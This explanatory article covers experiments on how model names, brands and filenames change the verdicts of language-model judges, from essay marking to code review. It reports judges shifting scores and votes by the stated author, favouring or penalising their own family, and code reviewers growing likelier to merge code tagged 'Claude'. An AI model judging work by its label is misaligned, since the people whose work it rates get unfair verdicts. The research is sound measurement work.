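# How model names, brands and claimed affiliations change the judgments of language models

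## How an identity-label experiment works

Developers and researchers use large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to grade essays, rank other models' answers, and review computer code before it goes into a product. A model used this way is called a judge. The work it evaluates often comes with a statement of its origin. A filename may contain a person's name, a line above a block of code may name the program that wrote it, and messages in a system of several models may carry their senders' names. An identity-label experiment tests whether such a statement changes the judge's verdict. The experimenter keeps the work the same, changes only the stated source, and compares the verdicts.

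The method is older than language models. In a 2004 study, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan varied the names on CVs and recorded how employers responded. Economists have also compared refereeing with and without the author's name on the manuscript. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Popov, an economist at Cardiff University, applied the method to language models by renaming files. He did so because leading economics journals have started to use Refine.ink, an AI refereeing service, on manuscripts before publication.

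### What a judge does

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as a formula:

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the work, C is the context around it (instructions, scoring criteria and anything else in the prompt), ⊕ joins the two into one input, P is the model, and E is the evaluation it produces. An identity label is any statement shown to the model, true or false, about who or what produced the work. The label is part of C, so the experimenter can change it while keeping x identical.

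The judge may score a single item, say from 1 to 10, or compare two items and pick the better one, with or without the option of a tie. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), another survey, calls these "point-wise" and "pairwise" judging. The prompts in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which later studies have adapted, include instructions to be impartial, to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to ignore the order of the answers when there are two.

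A judge can pick a clear winner between two answers even though its own average scores for them hardly differ, which *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) calls the "pairwise–pointwise gap". A label that shifts a score by only a tenth of a point could therefore settle a choice between two nearly equal answers, so its effect may look negligible in scores but large in choices.

In a third form, the judge either approves a piece of work or sends it for testing. The prompt may state the loss from each mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test takes 5 minutes and repairing an approved bug takes 100. If p is the probability of a bug, approving without a test leads to an expected 100p minutes of repair, so a judge that minimises expected time should test whenever p is above 5%. A label can flip the decision only if it moves the judge's estimate across that threshold. The same reaction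 to a name may therefore flip many decisions at one ratio of test time to repair time and none at another. With some models, the experimenter can also read the probability of "approve", which reveals shifts too small to flip a decision.

### The conditions and what they rule out

The baseline is the blind condition, in which the judge sees the work without a label. Other conditions add a true label (the real source), a false label (a different source) or a placebo label (an invented or meaningless name). The label effect is the change in the judge's verdict that the label causes when the work is identical.

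When a judge scores the same text under two labels, differences in the text can't explain a gap between the scores, but the experimenter still can't tell which label caused it. If a judge scores an essay higher under "yours" than under "another model's", it may be raising its score for the first label, lowering it for the second, or both. To find out, the experimenter also needs the judge's score for the same essay with no label.

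A placebo label controls for the effect of adding any label at all. Any label adds words to the prompt and suggests that the source is relevant, and either of these might shift a score whatever the name is. As a placebo, Popov's second experiment included files whose names ended in "_v2", which lengthens the filename without naming an author. If a made-up model name moves scores as far as "Claude" does, the judge is reacting to attribution itself and not to Claude's reputation. A real name can also act as a placebo if the model was released after the judge's training data ended, because the judge has no associations with that name. Careful experimenters therefore check, in a separate conversation, which names the judge recognises.

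Company names and the words "your own" test different things. An own-family label, which names the judge's own model family, refers to the judge but also brings in whatever reputation the brand has. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided brands for this reason in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* and used only the phrases "your own selection" and "another language model".

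The design also includes how the label reaches the judge. Popov wanted to upload renamed files, but OpenRouter, the service that passed his requests to the models, removed the filenames, so he put them in the text of the prompt. A label in the prompt, one in a file's metadata and one that the judge comes across while opening a file are three different treatments, and an effect found with one may not carry over to the others.

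### Better work, familiar style and the label

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own work above equally good work by others. Researchers first reported it on unlabeled text, where the main difficulty is establishing that the work is equally good. If a judge scores its own essays above another model's, its essays may be better. They may also be no better but full of phrasings the judge would itself produce, and the judge may give familiar text higher scores. If the essays carried labels, the judge may have reacted to those.

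A judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, and tasks with checkable answers help to rule this out. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses such tasks to separate cases where a judge correctly picks its own answer from cases where it picks its own wrong one. Picking its own wrong answer is still not proof of self-preference, because a judge that cannot solve a question may also be unable to spot a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote the answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore compare how a judge votes on its own answers with how it votes on another model's. Leniency toward both is poor judging rather than self-preference.

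Style is harder to remove, because it runs through everything a model writes. Popov's first experiment used four texts that he had written himself and that had not been online before, so no judge could be looking at its own prose. Chae and colleagues had each of their ten models choose 20 items from the same pool of 200 ready-made sentences describing story elements, and the judges scored the selections. A model's phrasing therefore couldn't identify it, though its choice of story elements still could.

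An identity-label experiment shows a judge the same text under different labels. Because quality and style stay the same, comparing the judgments isolates the effect of the label. Evidence of a label effect is therefore not evidence that the judge favours its own unlabelled text, or the reverse.

### A two-by-two example

An experimenter can measure both at once by crossing the real source with the stated one, which gives four cells. Chae and colleagues used this design. The scores below are invented examples of a judge's average marks out of 10.

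| Real source | Label: "your own" | Label: "another model's" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own text | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Another model's text | 6.6 | 6.1 |

Within a row, only the label changes. The difference is 7.0 − 6.5 = 0.5 for the judge's own text and 6.6 − 6.1 = 0.5 for the other model's, so the label effect is 0.5. Within a column, only the text changes, and the differences are 7.0 − 6.6 = 0.4 and 6.5 − 6.1 = 0.4, so the content effect is 0.4. The content effect combines the effects of better work and familiar style, which the table cannot separate.

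An experiment with only truthful labels would yield just two of the four cells, 7.0 and 6.1. The gap of 0.9 is the sum of the label effect and the content effect, so reporting it as the label effect alone would give nearly twice the true figure.

Suppose the blind scores (also invented) are 6.8 for the judge's own text and 6.4 for the other model's. The label "your own" then adds 0.2 to either text, and "another model's" subtracts 0.3. The penalty accounts for more of the 0.5-point gap between the labels than the bonus does, and we could not tell this from the four labelled cells alone.

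Chae and colleagues estimate the same quantities with a regression:

score = β₀ + β_L · label + β_A · actual + β_LA · (label × actual) + judge + item

With "own" coded as 1 and "other" as 0, the invented table gives β₀ = 6.1, β_L = 0.5 and β_A = 0.4. The judge and item terms allow for some judges being stricter and some items scoring higher. The interaction, β_LA, is zero here because the label adds the same amount to both texts' scores. If the judge's own text had instead scored 6.9 under the label "another model's", the label effect would be 0.1 on its own text and 0.5 on the other, and β_LA would be −0.4. A judge that recognised its own writing and discounted the false label might produce this pattern.

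Chae and colleagues also matched their items for quality before adding labels. They paired a selection by the judge with one by another model only if the judge's blind scores for the two were within 0.25 points overall, on a seven-point scale, and within one point on each of four criteria. If the matching works, β_A should be near zero, so it serves as a check on the procedure. Because the matching uses the judge's own scores, it already includes any preference the judge has for familiar work. This is enough to isolate the label's effect, but the paired items may still differ in quality.

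### Repeated runs, order and confidence intervals

A judge that gets the same prompt twice may return two different verdicts. Models normally draw each word at random from a set of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Setting it to zero reduces the variation, but *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) points out that a model running on a company's servers can still give different answers to the same prompt. If an experimenter runs each condition once and finds 20 changed verdicts in 100, some of the 20 would have changed even without a label.

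The remedy is to rerun the judge with nothing changed and see how often the verdict moves. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, define two rates for this. The consistency rate is the share of items on which the judge repeats its verdict in an unchanged rerun, and the robustness rate is the share on which it gives the same verdict after the change under test. With an invented consistency rate of 88% and a robustness rate of 80%, about 8 of the 20 changed verdicts per hundred go beyond what a plain rerun would produce. Yorke, who varied a judge's instructions and not its labels, goes one step further and reruns both versions, because one may be steadier than the other. Applied to labels, that gives:

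excess = (changes between blind and labelled runs) − ½ × (changes between two blind runs + changes between two labelled runs)

The smaller the effect an experiment should be able to detect, the more runs it needs. Popov wanted to detect a difference of 0.1 on a ten-point scale. His pilot had shown a random spread (standard deviation) of about 0.54 points, and the standard formula for comparing two labels then gives roughly 600 runs per label. That is about 150 for each of his four documents, and he ran 152. More runs reduce random error but don't remove a judge's bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) says that repetition "sharpens a biased estimate", so a judge that is too harsh will still be too harsh after a thousand runs. This is less of a problem in label experiments than in ordinary grading, because harshness that applies equally under both labels cancels when the experimenter subtracts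 one label's score from the other's.

Order matters because judges can favour the answer that comes first or the one that comes last. If the answer labelled "Gemini" always came first, a preference for the first answer would look like a preference for Gemini. Experimenters therefore randomise the order, or present every pair in both orders and average the results, as Yorke does. Averaging turns a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other into a narrow win, although the judge declared a winner only once. The requests should also be sent in random order, in case the company changes something on its servers partway through. Popov sent each request as a separate conversation so that a judge never saw one document under two names.

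A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data. Its width depends heavily on how the experimenter subtracts the scores. In another invented example, the scores of 100 essays have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Treating the scores under label A and label B as two unrelated groups gives a 95% interval of about ±0.42 around the label effect, so a true effect of 0.2 would be hard to distinguish from zero. But every essay appears under both labels, so the experimenter can subtract essay by essay, which removes the differences between good and bad essays. If the resulting differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval shrinks to about ±0.10. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired calculation wherever it is practicable, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls it extra power "for free".

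Repeated runs on the same texts give a more precise estimate of the label effect on those texts, but only more texts can show whether it holds for others. Yorke's intervals account for this by resampling whole items, with all the runs of an item kept together. Popov's first experiment has thousands of runs on only four documents, so its narrow intervals describe the effect on those four and provide little evidence about other documents.

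### Average effects and single items

A label's effect on one text is an item-level effect, and the average effect is the mean of these over all the texts. The two can differ greatly. If a label changes the scores of four essays by +0.8, −0.6, +0.5 and −0.7, the average effect is zero, although every score changed by at least half a point. An experimenter who looked only at the average would miss these changes. Similarly, in choices between two answers, a label that turns ten losses into wins and ten wins into losses changes twenty verdicts but leaves the win rate the same. A label might well have such mixed effects. For instance, a model name with a reputation for programming could raise the score of a piece of code and lower the score of a poem.

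Random noise also scatters item-level effects around zero, so a spread alone proves little. If single scores vary by 0.5 from run to run and each essay gets 12 runs per label, noise alone would give the four effects a typical size of about 0.2. The effects in the example have a typical size of about 0.66, far more than noise would produce. Popov does this more formally by splitting the variation that labels cause into a persistent part, which is the same for every document, and a part that depends on the combination of label and document. If the persistent part has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other part 0.2, the persistent share of the variance is 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²), or 20%.

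Which of the two figures matters depends on how the verdicts are used. Ranking two models over hundreds of prompts mostly requires the average to be right. But a person whose manuscript is judged once is affected by the change in that one verdict, and an opposite change in someone else's verdict doesn't help them. Yorke recommends reporting both the change in the average and the share of individual verdicts that changed, alongside the same two figures for an unchanged rerun.

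## Model names attached to written text

In 2024, Ye and colleagues gave six judges 439 pairs of answers. Each judge compared the answers once as "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", and once under the names of the models that had written them. Newer models have since replaced all six judges, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they show how small a name effect can look next to ordinary randomness. The table compares each judge's consistency rate, measured by rerunning the comparison unchanged, with its robustness rate, measured by showing the names.

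| Judge | Same verdict, unchanged rerun | Same verdict, names shown | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90.6% | 86.2% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 85.8% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 86.8% | 5.7 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 83.5% | 4.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 87.5% | 4.0 |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 87.7% | 2.7 |

On average, the names changed between three and four more verdicts in a hundred than a plain rerun did. With 439 pairs, chance could easily move each difference by two points, so the results for GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen2 are compatible with no effect. GPT-4o's difference of 5.7 points is harder to explain by chance.

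These figures come from judges whose prompt told them not to favour certain names. They also don't show the direction of the change, so a judge that always moved towards the more famous model could get the same figure as one that moved at random. Other additions to the prompt had much larger effects. When Ye and colleagues added a sentence claiming that most people preferred one of the answers, the judges kept only 61% to 79% of their verdicts.

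The paper calls the effect of names "compassion fade", a term from *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023). In psychology, compassion fade is the decline in empathy as the number of identifiable people grows. Koo and colleagues redefined it as any difference between judgments under real model names and judgments under aliases such as "System Star".

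Koo and colleagues had 16 models judge one another's answers to 50 questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. Using real names instead of aliases had large effects, mostly on the judges' consistency. GPT-4 picked the first answer in both orders on 17% of pairs under aliases and 46% under real names. It picked the last answer in both orders on 6% of pairs under aliases and 33% under real names. GPT-4 also preferred its own answers 78% of the time under aliases and 6% under real names, while Koala, a much smaller model, went from 48% to 86%. The researchers concede that random names might have had a similar effect, which a placebo label would have tested.

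### Votes and ratings for thirty blog posts

Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, tested which model names help or hurt a text's evaluation, using ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles, and then judged all 30 posts in four conditions: without labels, with true labels, and with two sets of false labels. In the first false set, ChatGPT's posts carried the name Gemini, Gemini's carried Claude and Claude's carried ChatGPT. The second set rotated the names the other way. The judges voted for the best post on each title and rated every post from 0 to 10 for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

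The name "Claude" raised a post's share of the votes and the name "Gemini" lowered it. When posts carried their true labels, each of the three judges gave Claude's posts 54% to 60% of its votes, where an even split would be 33%. Gemini's posts got no votes from Claude, 1.3% from ChatGPT and 11.3% from Gemini itself. When the posts were unlabelled, Claude and ChatGPT had also given Gemini's posts only 7% to 12% of their votes, but Gemini had given them 45.3%. Something other than the posts' quality therefore caused the 34-point drop in Gemini's votes for its own posts.

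The next table shows how each judge voted on its own posts. For any one judge, the posts are the same in every row.

| Judge | Votes for its own posts, blind | Name shown on those posts | Votes with that name | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 50.0% | ChatGPT (true) | 44.7% | −5.3 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 50.0% | Gemini | 25.8% | −24.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7% | Claude (true) | 60.0% | +13.3 |
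| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7% | ChatGPT | 54.2% | +7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7% | Gemini | 18.5% | −28.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3% | Gemini (true) | 11.3% | −34.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3% | Claude | 51.4% | +6.1 |

Saraf and colleagues conclude from the first set of false labels that judges consistently favoured posts they "believed to be their own". Their own examples contradict this. Gemini's votes for posts labelled "Claude" rose from 11.3% to 51.4%, and 54.2% of Claude's votes went to posts labelled "ChatGPT". In both cases the judge had written the posts itself, so if it believed the label, it was voting for a competitor.

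Gemini gave its own posts far fewer votes when they carried its own name, and ChatGPT gave its own slightly fewer. Only Claude's votes rose with its own name, and since the other two judges also favoured that name, Claude may have been responding to the brand's reputation rather than to the brand being its own. The one figure in the paper that supports the claim is a rise of 8 to 10 percentage points in informativeness ratings when a post falsely carried the judge's own name. That is hard to reconcile with the coherence ratings, which were lowest for posts labelled "Gemini" (77% to 82%) and highest for posts labelled "Claude" (88% to 89%).

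The paper reports shifts of up to 50 percentage points in votes and at most 12 in ratings. The largest vote shift for which it gives both percentages is about 42 points, as Claude's votes for its own posts fell from 60.0% under its own name to 18.5% under Gemini's. That shift is between two labels, and the largest change from the blind condition in the table is 34 points. Gemini's votes for its own posts were 40 points lower under the name "Gemini" than under "Claude". Compared with the blind condition, the name "Gemini" lowered them by 34 points and "Claude" raised them by 6.

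Even the comparison with the blind condition does not isolate the effect of a single name, because the three posts on a title compete for the same votes and Saraf and colleagues changed all three names at once. When Claude's posts carried the name Gemini, ChatGPT's posts carried the name Claude. Claude's posts may have lost votes because their own label got worse or because a competitor's got better. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to relabel one post and leave the others blind.

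Ratings have less of this problem, because a judge can raise one post's mark without lowering another's. The largest shift in ratings was 12 percentage points, or 1.2 points on the ten-point scale. It occurred mainly in informativeness, while ratings for conciseness hardly changed.

The sample is only ten titles. A percentage such as 1.34 can't come from ten single votes, so the judges presumably voted many times on each title, but the paper doesn't report how many. It also gives no confidence intervals or significance tests. If a judge's votes on each title all went the same way, a vote share of 50% would have a margin of error of about ±31 points. Comparing the same posts across conditions reduces that margin, but changes of 5 or 7 points could still easily be noise. The penalty for the name "Gemini" is more credible, because it appears with all three judges and lowers the vote share of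 a judge's own posts by at least 24 points each time.

### Six filenames and four documents

Popov used newer judges (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) and a less conspicuous label. Each judge saw one document at a time, and only the filename mentioned a source. His first experiment used an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, an extract from a book for a general audience, and a 340-word exam answer on Cournot's model of competition between firms. He picked texts that were not very good so that the marks had room to rise. The file was called "Document", or "Document from" followed by Sergey (his own first name), Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He asked for a mark for writing quality from 0 to 10, to one decimal place, with no explanation. Three judges, four documents, six filenames and 152 repetitions gave 10,944 marks.

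Popov had registered his comparisons in advance, and most of them pool several labels. Subtracting them from one another gives the average effect of each kind of name, measured against the file with no name:

| Judge | Own family's name | Rivals' names | "Sergey" | "Chen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.06 | −0.02 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.18 | +0.28 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.13 | −0.18 | +0.09 | +0.03 |

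Human names raised the average mark given by every judge. Model names lowered the marks given by Sol and Argon. Sonnet gave higher marks with any name attached, human or model, which looks more like a reaction to attribution in general than to any particular brand.

The three judges did not consistently favour their own family. Marks given under the judge's own family's name differed from those given under rivals' names by −0.04 for Sol, −0.10 for Sonnet and +0.05 for Argon. Sonnet's figure is negative even though the name "Claude" raised the marks it gave by 0.18, because "ChatGPT" and "Gemini" raised them by more.

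Popov included "Chen" because a University of Zurich study, summarised in UZH's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, had found a strong bias against Chinese authorship. On average, his judges scored "Chen" at most 0.05 points below "Sergey". Separate sections below cover claims that an author is an expert, a human, an AI or of a given nationality, and the anonymous label "your own", which Chae and colleagues tested.

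Average effects of 0.1 or 0.2 on a ten-point scale are mostly negligible, but the results for single documents are far less stable. The next table breaks down the own-family effect (the mark under the judge's own family's name minus the mark under the rivals' names) by document.

| Judge | Assignment | Book extract | Chess overview | Exam answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.03 | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
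| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.09 | −0.56 | −0.49 | +0.75 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.07 | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

Sonnet's effect ranges from −0.56 on the book extract to +0.75 on the exam answer. The negative effect came mostly from the rivals' names, which raised the book extract's mark by 0.52 compared with no name, while "Claude" made almost no difference. The positive effect came mostly from "Claude", which raised the exam answer's mark by 0.68, while the rivals' names made little difference.

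Argon's scores changed with the human name attached to a text, although they look steady in this table. It scored the exam answer 0.24 points higher under "Chen" than under "Sergey", and the book extract 0.35 points lower.

Popov also compared the marks each document got under its best and worst filenames. The gap was widest on the book extract for all three models, at 0.39 points for Sol, 0.85 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Argon. Sonnet's 0.85-point gap was 44% of the 1.9-point difference between its average marks for the highest- and lowest-rated of the four documents.

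A label's effect also varies from mark to mark. Sonnet gave a mark of 3.5, 4.5 or 5.8 in 76% of its replies. An average increase of 0.1 from such a judge might mean that one reply in ten gives 4.5 instead of 3.5 and the other nine are unchanged. In that case, a label would either raise the mark of a manuscript judged once by a whole point or leave it unchanged.

### How the file reaches the judge

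OpenRouter removes filenames, so all of these marks came from prompts that contained the filename and the document as text. Popov checked whether this mattered by running one case in other ways. In that case, Sonnet marked the exam answer with and without "Claude" in the filename.

When he sent the filename and text through OpenRouter, the average mark was 3.56 without the name and 4.25 with it. He then ran the test through Claude, where an instance of Claude Opus opened instances of Sonnet and gave them the same text. The averages were 5.57 without the name and 5.58 with it. When the Sonnet instances opened uploaded files instead, the averages were 4.77 without the name and 4.49 with it. The name changed the average by +0.69, +0.01 or −0.28, depending only on how the text was delivered.

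Popov attributes the change in the label effect to reading a file with a tool instead of finding its text in the prompt. This can explain the difference between the second and third set-ups, but not the one between the first and second, which both put the text in the prompt. Those two differ in what surrounded the text, such as the tools available to the judge and the instructions it had already received. These differences removed an effect of 0.69 points and raised the mark for the unlabelled document by two points, which is more than any filename did in the main experiment.

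This exploratory check used one judge and one document, so we can't tell from it which delivery method generally produces the larger effect. But it limits how far the +0.75 in the table above can be generalised, because that figure depends on the particular prompt as much as on Sonnet. A refereeing service that opens uploaded manuscripts would resemble the third set-up more than the first.

### Ninety generated texts and the persistent share

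To test whether large document-specific effects were peculiar to those four texts, Popov wrote 30 briefs for a second experiment, ten each for academic texts, general essays and reports. The topics included eigenvalues, ways of making coffee and a road trip through Spain. A model from each of the three companies wrote a text for every brief. He added the "_v2" placebo and a filename naming "Catherine" to the original six filenames. With 90 texts, eight filenames, three judges and 12 repetitions, he collected 25,920 marks.

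A third of the texts now came from each judge's own family, so he could compare a judge's preference for its family's writing with the effect of its family's name. To measure the preference for the writing, he took the marks for files with no name and subtracted the marks expected given the judge's strictness and the writer's general performance. Sol marked its own family's texts 0.34 points above expectation, Argon 0.55 above and Sonnet 0.28 below. To measure the effect of the name, he compared the marks the family's own texts received under the family's name and under rivals' names. The difference was 0.02 points for Sol, 0.02 for Sonnet (indistinguishable from zero) and 0.16 for Argon. For all three judges, the unlabelled writing affected the marks several times as much as the name did.

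All three judges gave lower marks under model names than under human names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points. Sol and Argon did so on every one of the 30 briefs. Sonnet had shown almost no such difference on the four human-written documents. In Popov's pilot, Ling 3.0 Flash, which comes from none of the three named companies, also marked files with model names 0.24 points below files with human names.

The second experiment was mainly meant to measure the persistent share of the label variance, the part that is the same for every document. Excluding random scatter between repeated runs, this share was 64% in Sol's marks, 18% in Sonnet's and 63% in Argon's. The first experiment had given nearly the same estimates (57%, 19% and 62%), but they were very uncertain because it used only four documents. Sonnet's 95% interval was 10% to 88% in the first experiment and 13% to 26% in the second, which used 90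 texts.

If a journal editor knew Sonnet's average reaction to each name and subtracted it from every mark, about 82% of the label variance would remain. Variance is in squared units, so the typical label effect would still be √0.82, or 91%, of its original size. With Sol, 36% of the variance would remain, and the typical effect would shrink to √0.36, or 60%, of its original size. An average correction therefore leaves more than half of the effect in place even for the judges with more predictable reactions. Popov doesn't know why a given name helps one document and hurts another, and leaves the question to future research.

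### Why the two studies disagree

Saraf and colleagues report shifts of up to 50 percentage points in the share of votes, while Popov reports average effects of 0.1 to 0.2 points out of ten. Much of this gap comes from the different units. Both studies also collected ratings, and the largest shift in Saraf and colleagues' blog-post study was 1.2 points out of ten. The largest average effect of any kind of name in Popov's first experiment was 0.28, so the ratings still differ considerably, by a factor of roughly four.

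Votes can magnify small differences in ratings. In an invented example, two writers' posts are equally good on average, so each writer wins half of the titles. The gap between their ratings varies from title to title with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If the first writer's name adds 0.15 points to its ratings and the second's subtracts 0.15, the first writer will win about 84% of the titles. The names shift the gap in ratings by 0.3 points and the first writer's share of the votes by 34 percentage points, even though no judge in the example reacts more strongly than Popov's did.

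The magnification is greatest when texts are close in quality. Three short posts on the same title, all by capable models, probably differ less in quality than a chess overview and an exam answer. Ye and colleagues found that several kinds of bias changed more verdicts in the set of answer pairs that were closer in quality, and they offer the same explanation.

The blog-post study also made the names more noticeable. Its judges chose the best of three posts, each under the name of a competing company. Popov's judges saw one name at a time, inside a filename, and a phrase like "from Claude" could mean that Claude wrote the document or merely exported it. His prompt allowed only a number as an answer. Saraf and colleagues print the prompt that produced the posts but not the one that asked for the votes, so a reader can't tell whether its wording drew more attention to the names. Given how much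 the delivery changed Sonnet's marks for a single document, the wording might account for a good part of the difference between the two studies' results.

Small samples exaggerate headline figures. Three judges, three writers and three labelled conditions give 27 vote shares, each based on ten titles. The largest change among 27 noisy estimates usually overstates the true change, because noise helped to make it the largest. Popov's headline figures are averages, and his second experiment used 30 briefs.

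The judges also come from different generations, and at least one family's reaction to its own name has reversed. Gemini 2.5 Flash cut the votes for its own posts by 34 points when they carried its own name. Gemini 4 Argon marked its own family's name slightly above the rivals' names on the human-written documents, and 0.16 points above them on its own family's texts. Models learn opinions of brands from their training text, and more recent text may contain better opinions of Gemini. This is a guess, because the format changed along with the models. To separate the effects of model and format, an experimenter could have Sol, Sonnet and Argon vote on the thirty blog posts and also mark them one by one. This would not be expensive, as Popov paid about $48 for all 25,920 marks in his second experiment.

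## Model names attached to code under review

Code either passes its tests or fails them, so a reviewer's verdict can be checked, and an experimenter can compare the effect of a name with the effect of an actual bug. A user of the online forum LessWrong published such an experiment in September 2026. They used Claude to direct Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had noticed that Claude sometimes seemed to expect bugs in code that Codex hadn't written yet.

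The author had GPT-5.6 Sol write 100 pieces of Python code of 26 to 45 lines, each in a clean and a buggy version that differ by a single edit. In one pair, the clean version sorts values by size and the buggy version sorts them as text, which puts "10" before "9". Every clean version passes its tests, and every buggy version fails at least one. The author checked ten pairs by hand, and a Claude agent screened 53 more. The results use these 63 pairs.

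The reviewers were three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They had to answer MERGE, which accepts the code, or TEST, which sends it for testing. Only a "submitted by" tag changed between reviews of the same code. It named a model or was missing. If a reviewer gives MERGE a probability of m and TEST a probability of t, the experiment's measure is

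P(MERGE) = m / (m + t)

This is averaged over the clean and buggy versions. Reading the probabilities directly removes the noise between repeated runs, so the confidence intervals reflect only the choice of the 63 pairs.

Three meaningless names served as placebo labels, including a model that doesn't exist and "an external assistant". The author separately asked each reviewer whether it knew each model and who had developed it. To check whether reviewers had noticed the tag, the author asked them afterwards who had submitted the code, and they answered correctly 99.8% of the time.

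### When merging pays

In the main version of the prompt, a test takes 3 minutes and merging a bug loses 2 hours, so merging without testing saves time on average only if the chance of a bug is below 3/120, or 2.5%. A name that lowers the reviewer's estimate from 3% to 2% therefore changes the decision, while one that lowers it from 30% to 20% does not.

The author also tested other cost ratios, including 1:1. When a merged bug costs no more than a test, merging is never the worse choice, so a reviewer that minimised cost would always merge, whatever name was attached. Qwen still reacted to names at this ratio, so its reaction can't come only from a careful estimate of risk.

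### A name compared with a bug

The table shows P(MERGE) for Qwen in three languages. The author translated only the instructions and left the code, the tag and the two answer words unchanged.

| Qwen3.6-27B, 40:1 cost ratio | English | Polish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean code, no tag | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Buggy code, no tag | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Change with a placebo name | +0.077 | −0.021 | −0.031 |
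| Change with other families' names that Qwen knows | +0.100 | −0.010 | +0.015 |
| Change with "Claude Opus 4.6" | +0.189 | +0.031 | +0.080 |
| Qwen's own family minus other families | −0.056 | +0.005 | −0.011 |

In English, Qwen's probability of merging code was 0.07 higher for clean code than for buggy code. Adding the tag "Claude Opus 4.6" to the same code raised the probability by 0.189 (95% interval 0.171 to 0.208), between two and three times the effect of a bug. A placebo name raised it by 0.077, so about 0.11 of the increase is specific to the Claude tag.

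Qwen gave code a higher P(MERGE) under every Claude name, including the old Claude 3.5 Sonnet, than under any Qwen name. Qwen names still raised P(MERGE) by roughly 0.04 compared with no tag, but a meaningless name raised it more. A comparison with untagged code alone would therefore make it look as if Qwen trusts its own family.

These changes in probability may not change many decisions. Qwen's average P(MERGE) in English was about 0.125 without a tag and 0.31 with the Claude tag, so TEST was still the more likely answer for a typical piece of code. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of models that reviewed machine-learning papers, likewise found biases in the models' probabilities that hardly showed in their final ratings.

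The tag's effect on lost time depends on how a developer uses the probabilities. Suppose half of the code has a bug, and the system draws its answer at random in proportion to the probabilities. With Qwen's untagged English figures, the average loss is about 8 minutes per review. If the Claude tag adds 0.189 to the probability for both versions (the author reports only their average), the loss rises to about 19 minutes, compared with 3 minutes if everything were tested. If the system always takes the likelier answer instead, the tag matters only for code where the two answers were already almost equally likely.

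### The prompt language

With Polish or Chinese instructions, a placebo name made Qwen's judgments slightly less favorable instead of more favorable. Qwen also became more likely to merge code in general, and the gap between clean and buggy code widened to 0.12 in Polish and 0.17 in Chinese. The Claude tag therefore had about a quarter of the effect of a bug in Polish and about half in Chinese.

The Claude tag's effect on Qwen is more consistent across languages when measured against a placebo tag. It added about 0.11 more than the placebo in both English and Chinese, and about 0.05 more in Polish. The effect of having any tag at all varied by language, but Qwen favored the Claude name in all three. However, its penalty for its own family nearly disappeared outside English.

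### What the reviewers had in common

gpt-oss reacted to names in the opposite direction from Qwen. In English, at the 40:1 ratio, names from all 12 developers made it less likely to merge on average. It was most lenient toward OpenAI's names and harshest on the Gemma names, which flipped 34 of 126 decisions from MERGE to TEST. The single most penalised label was "an external assistant" (−0.20), which has no reputation.

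If the reviewers had absorbed one common reputation for each model from the internet, they should rank the names in a similar order. Spearman's rank correlation, which measures this similarity, is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. In English, the correlation was +0.15 between Qwen and Gemma, −0.25 between Qwen and gpt-oss, and −0.14 between Gemma and gpt-oss. Each of the last two correlations uses only seven names, so their intervals are wide (−0.71 to +0.14 and −0.61 to +0.46), but neither is compatible with close agreement.

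Each reviewer ranked the names fairly consistently. When the author split the code in half and compared the rankings from the two halves, the correlations were 0.96 for Qwen, 0.72 for Gemma and 0.68 for gpt-oss. Gemma ranked Mistral's names at the top, while gpt-oss ranked them in its bottom group.

The study also found no consistent loyalty to a country or a type of licence. In English, Qwen, which is Chinese, was 0.027 more likely to merge code with American names, but it favoured Chinese names by 0.012 in Polish and 0.039 in Chinese. Gemma and gpt-oss, which are American, showed differences of 0.022 or less between American and Chinese names. gpt-oss favoured closed models by 0.040, but it recognised only one open-weight name and four closed ones, two of which were GPT models, so this may reflect its leniency toward OpenAI.

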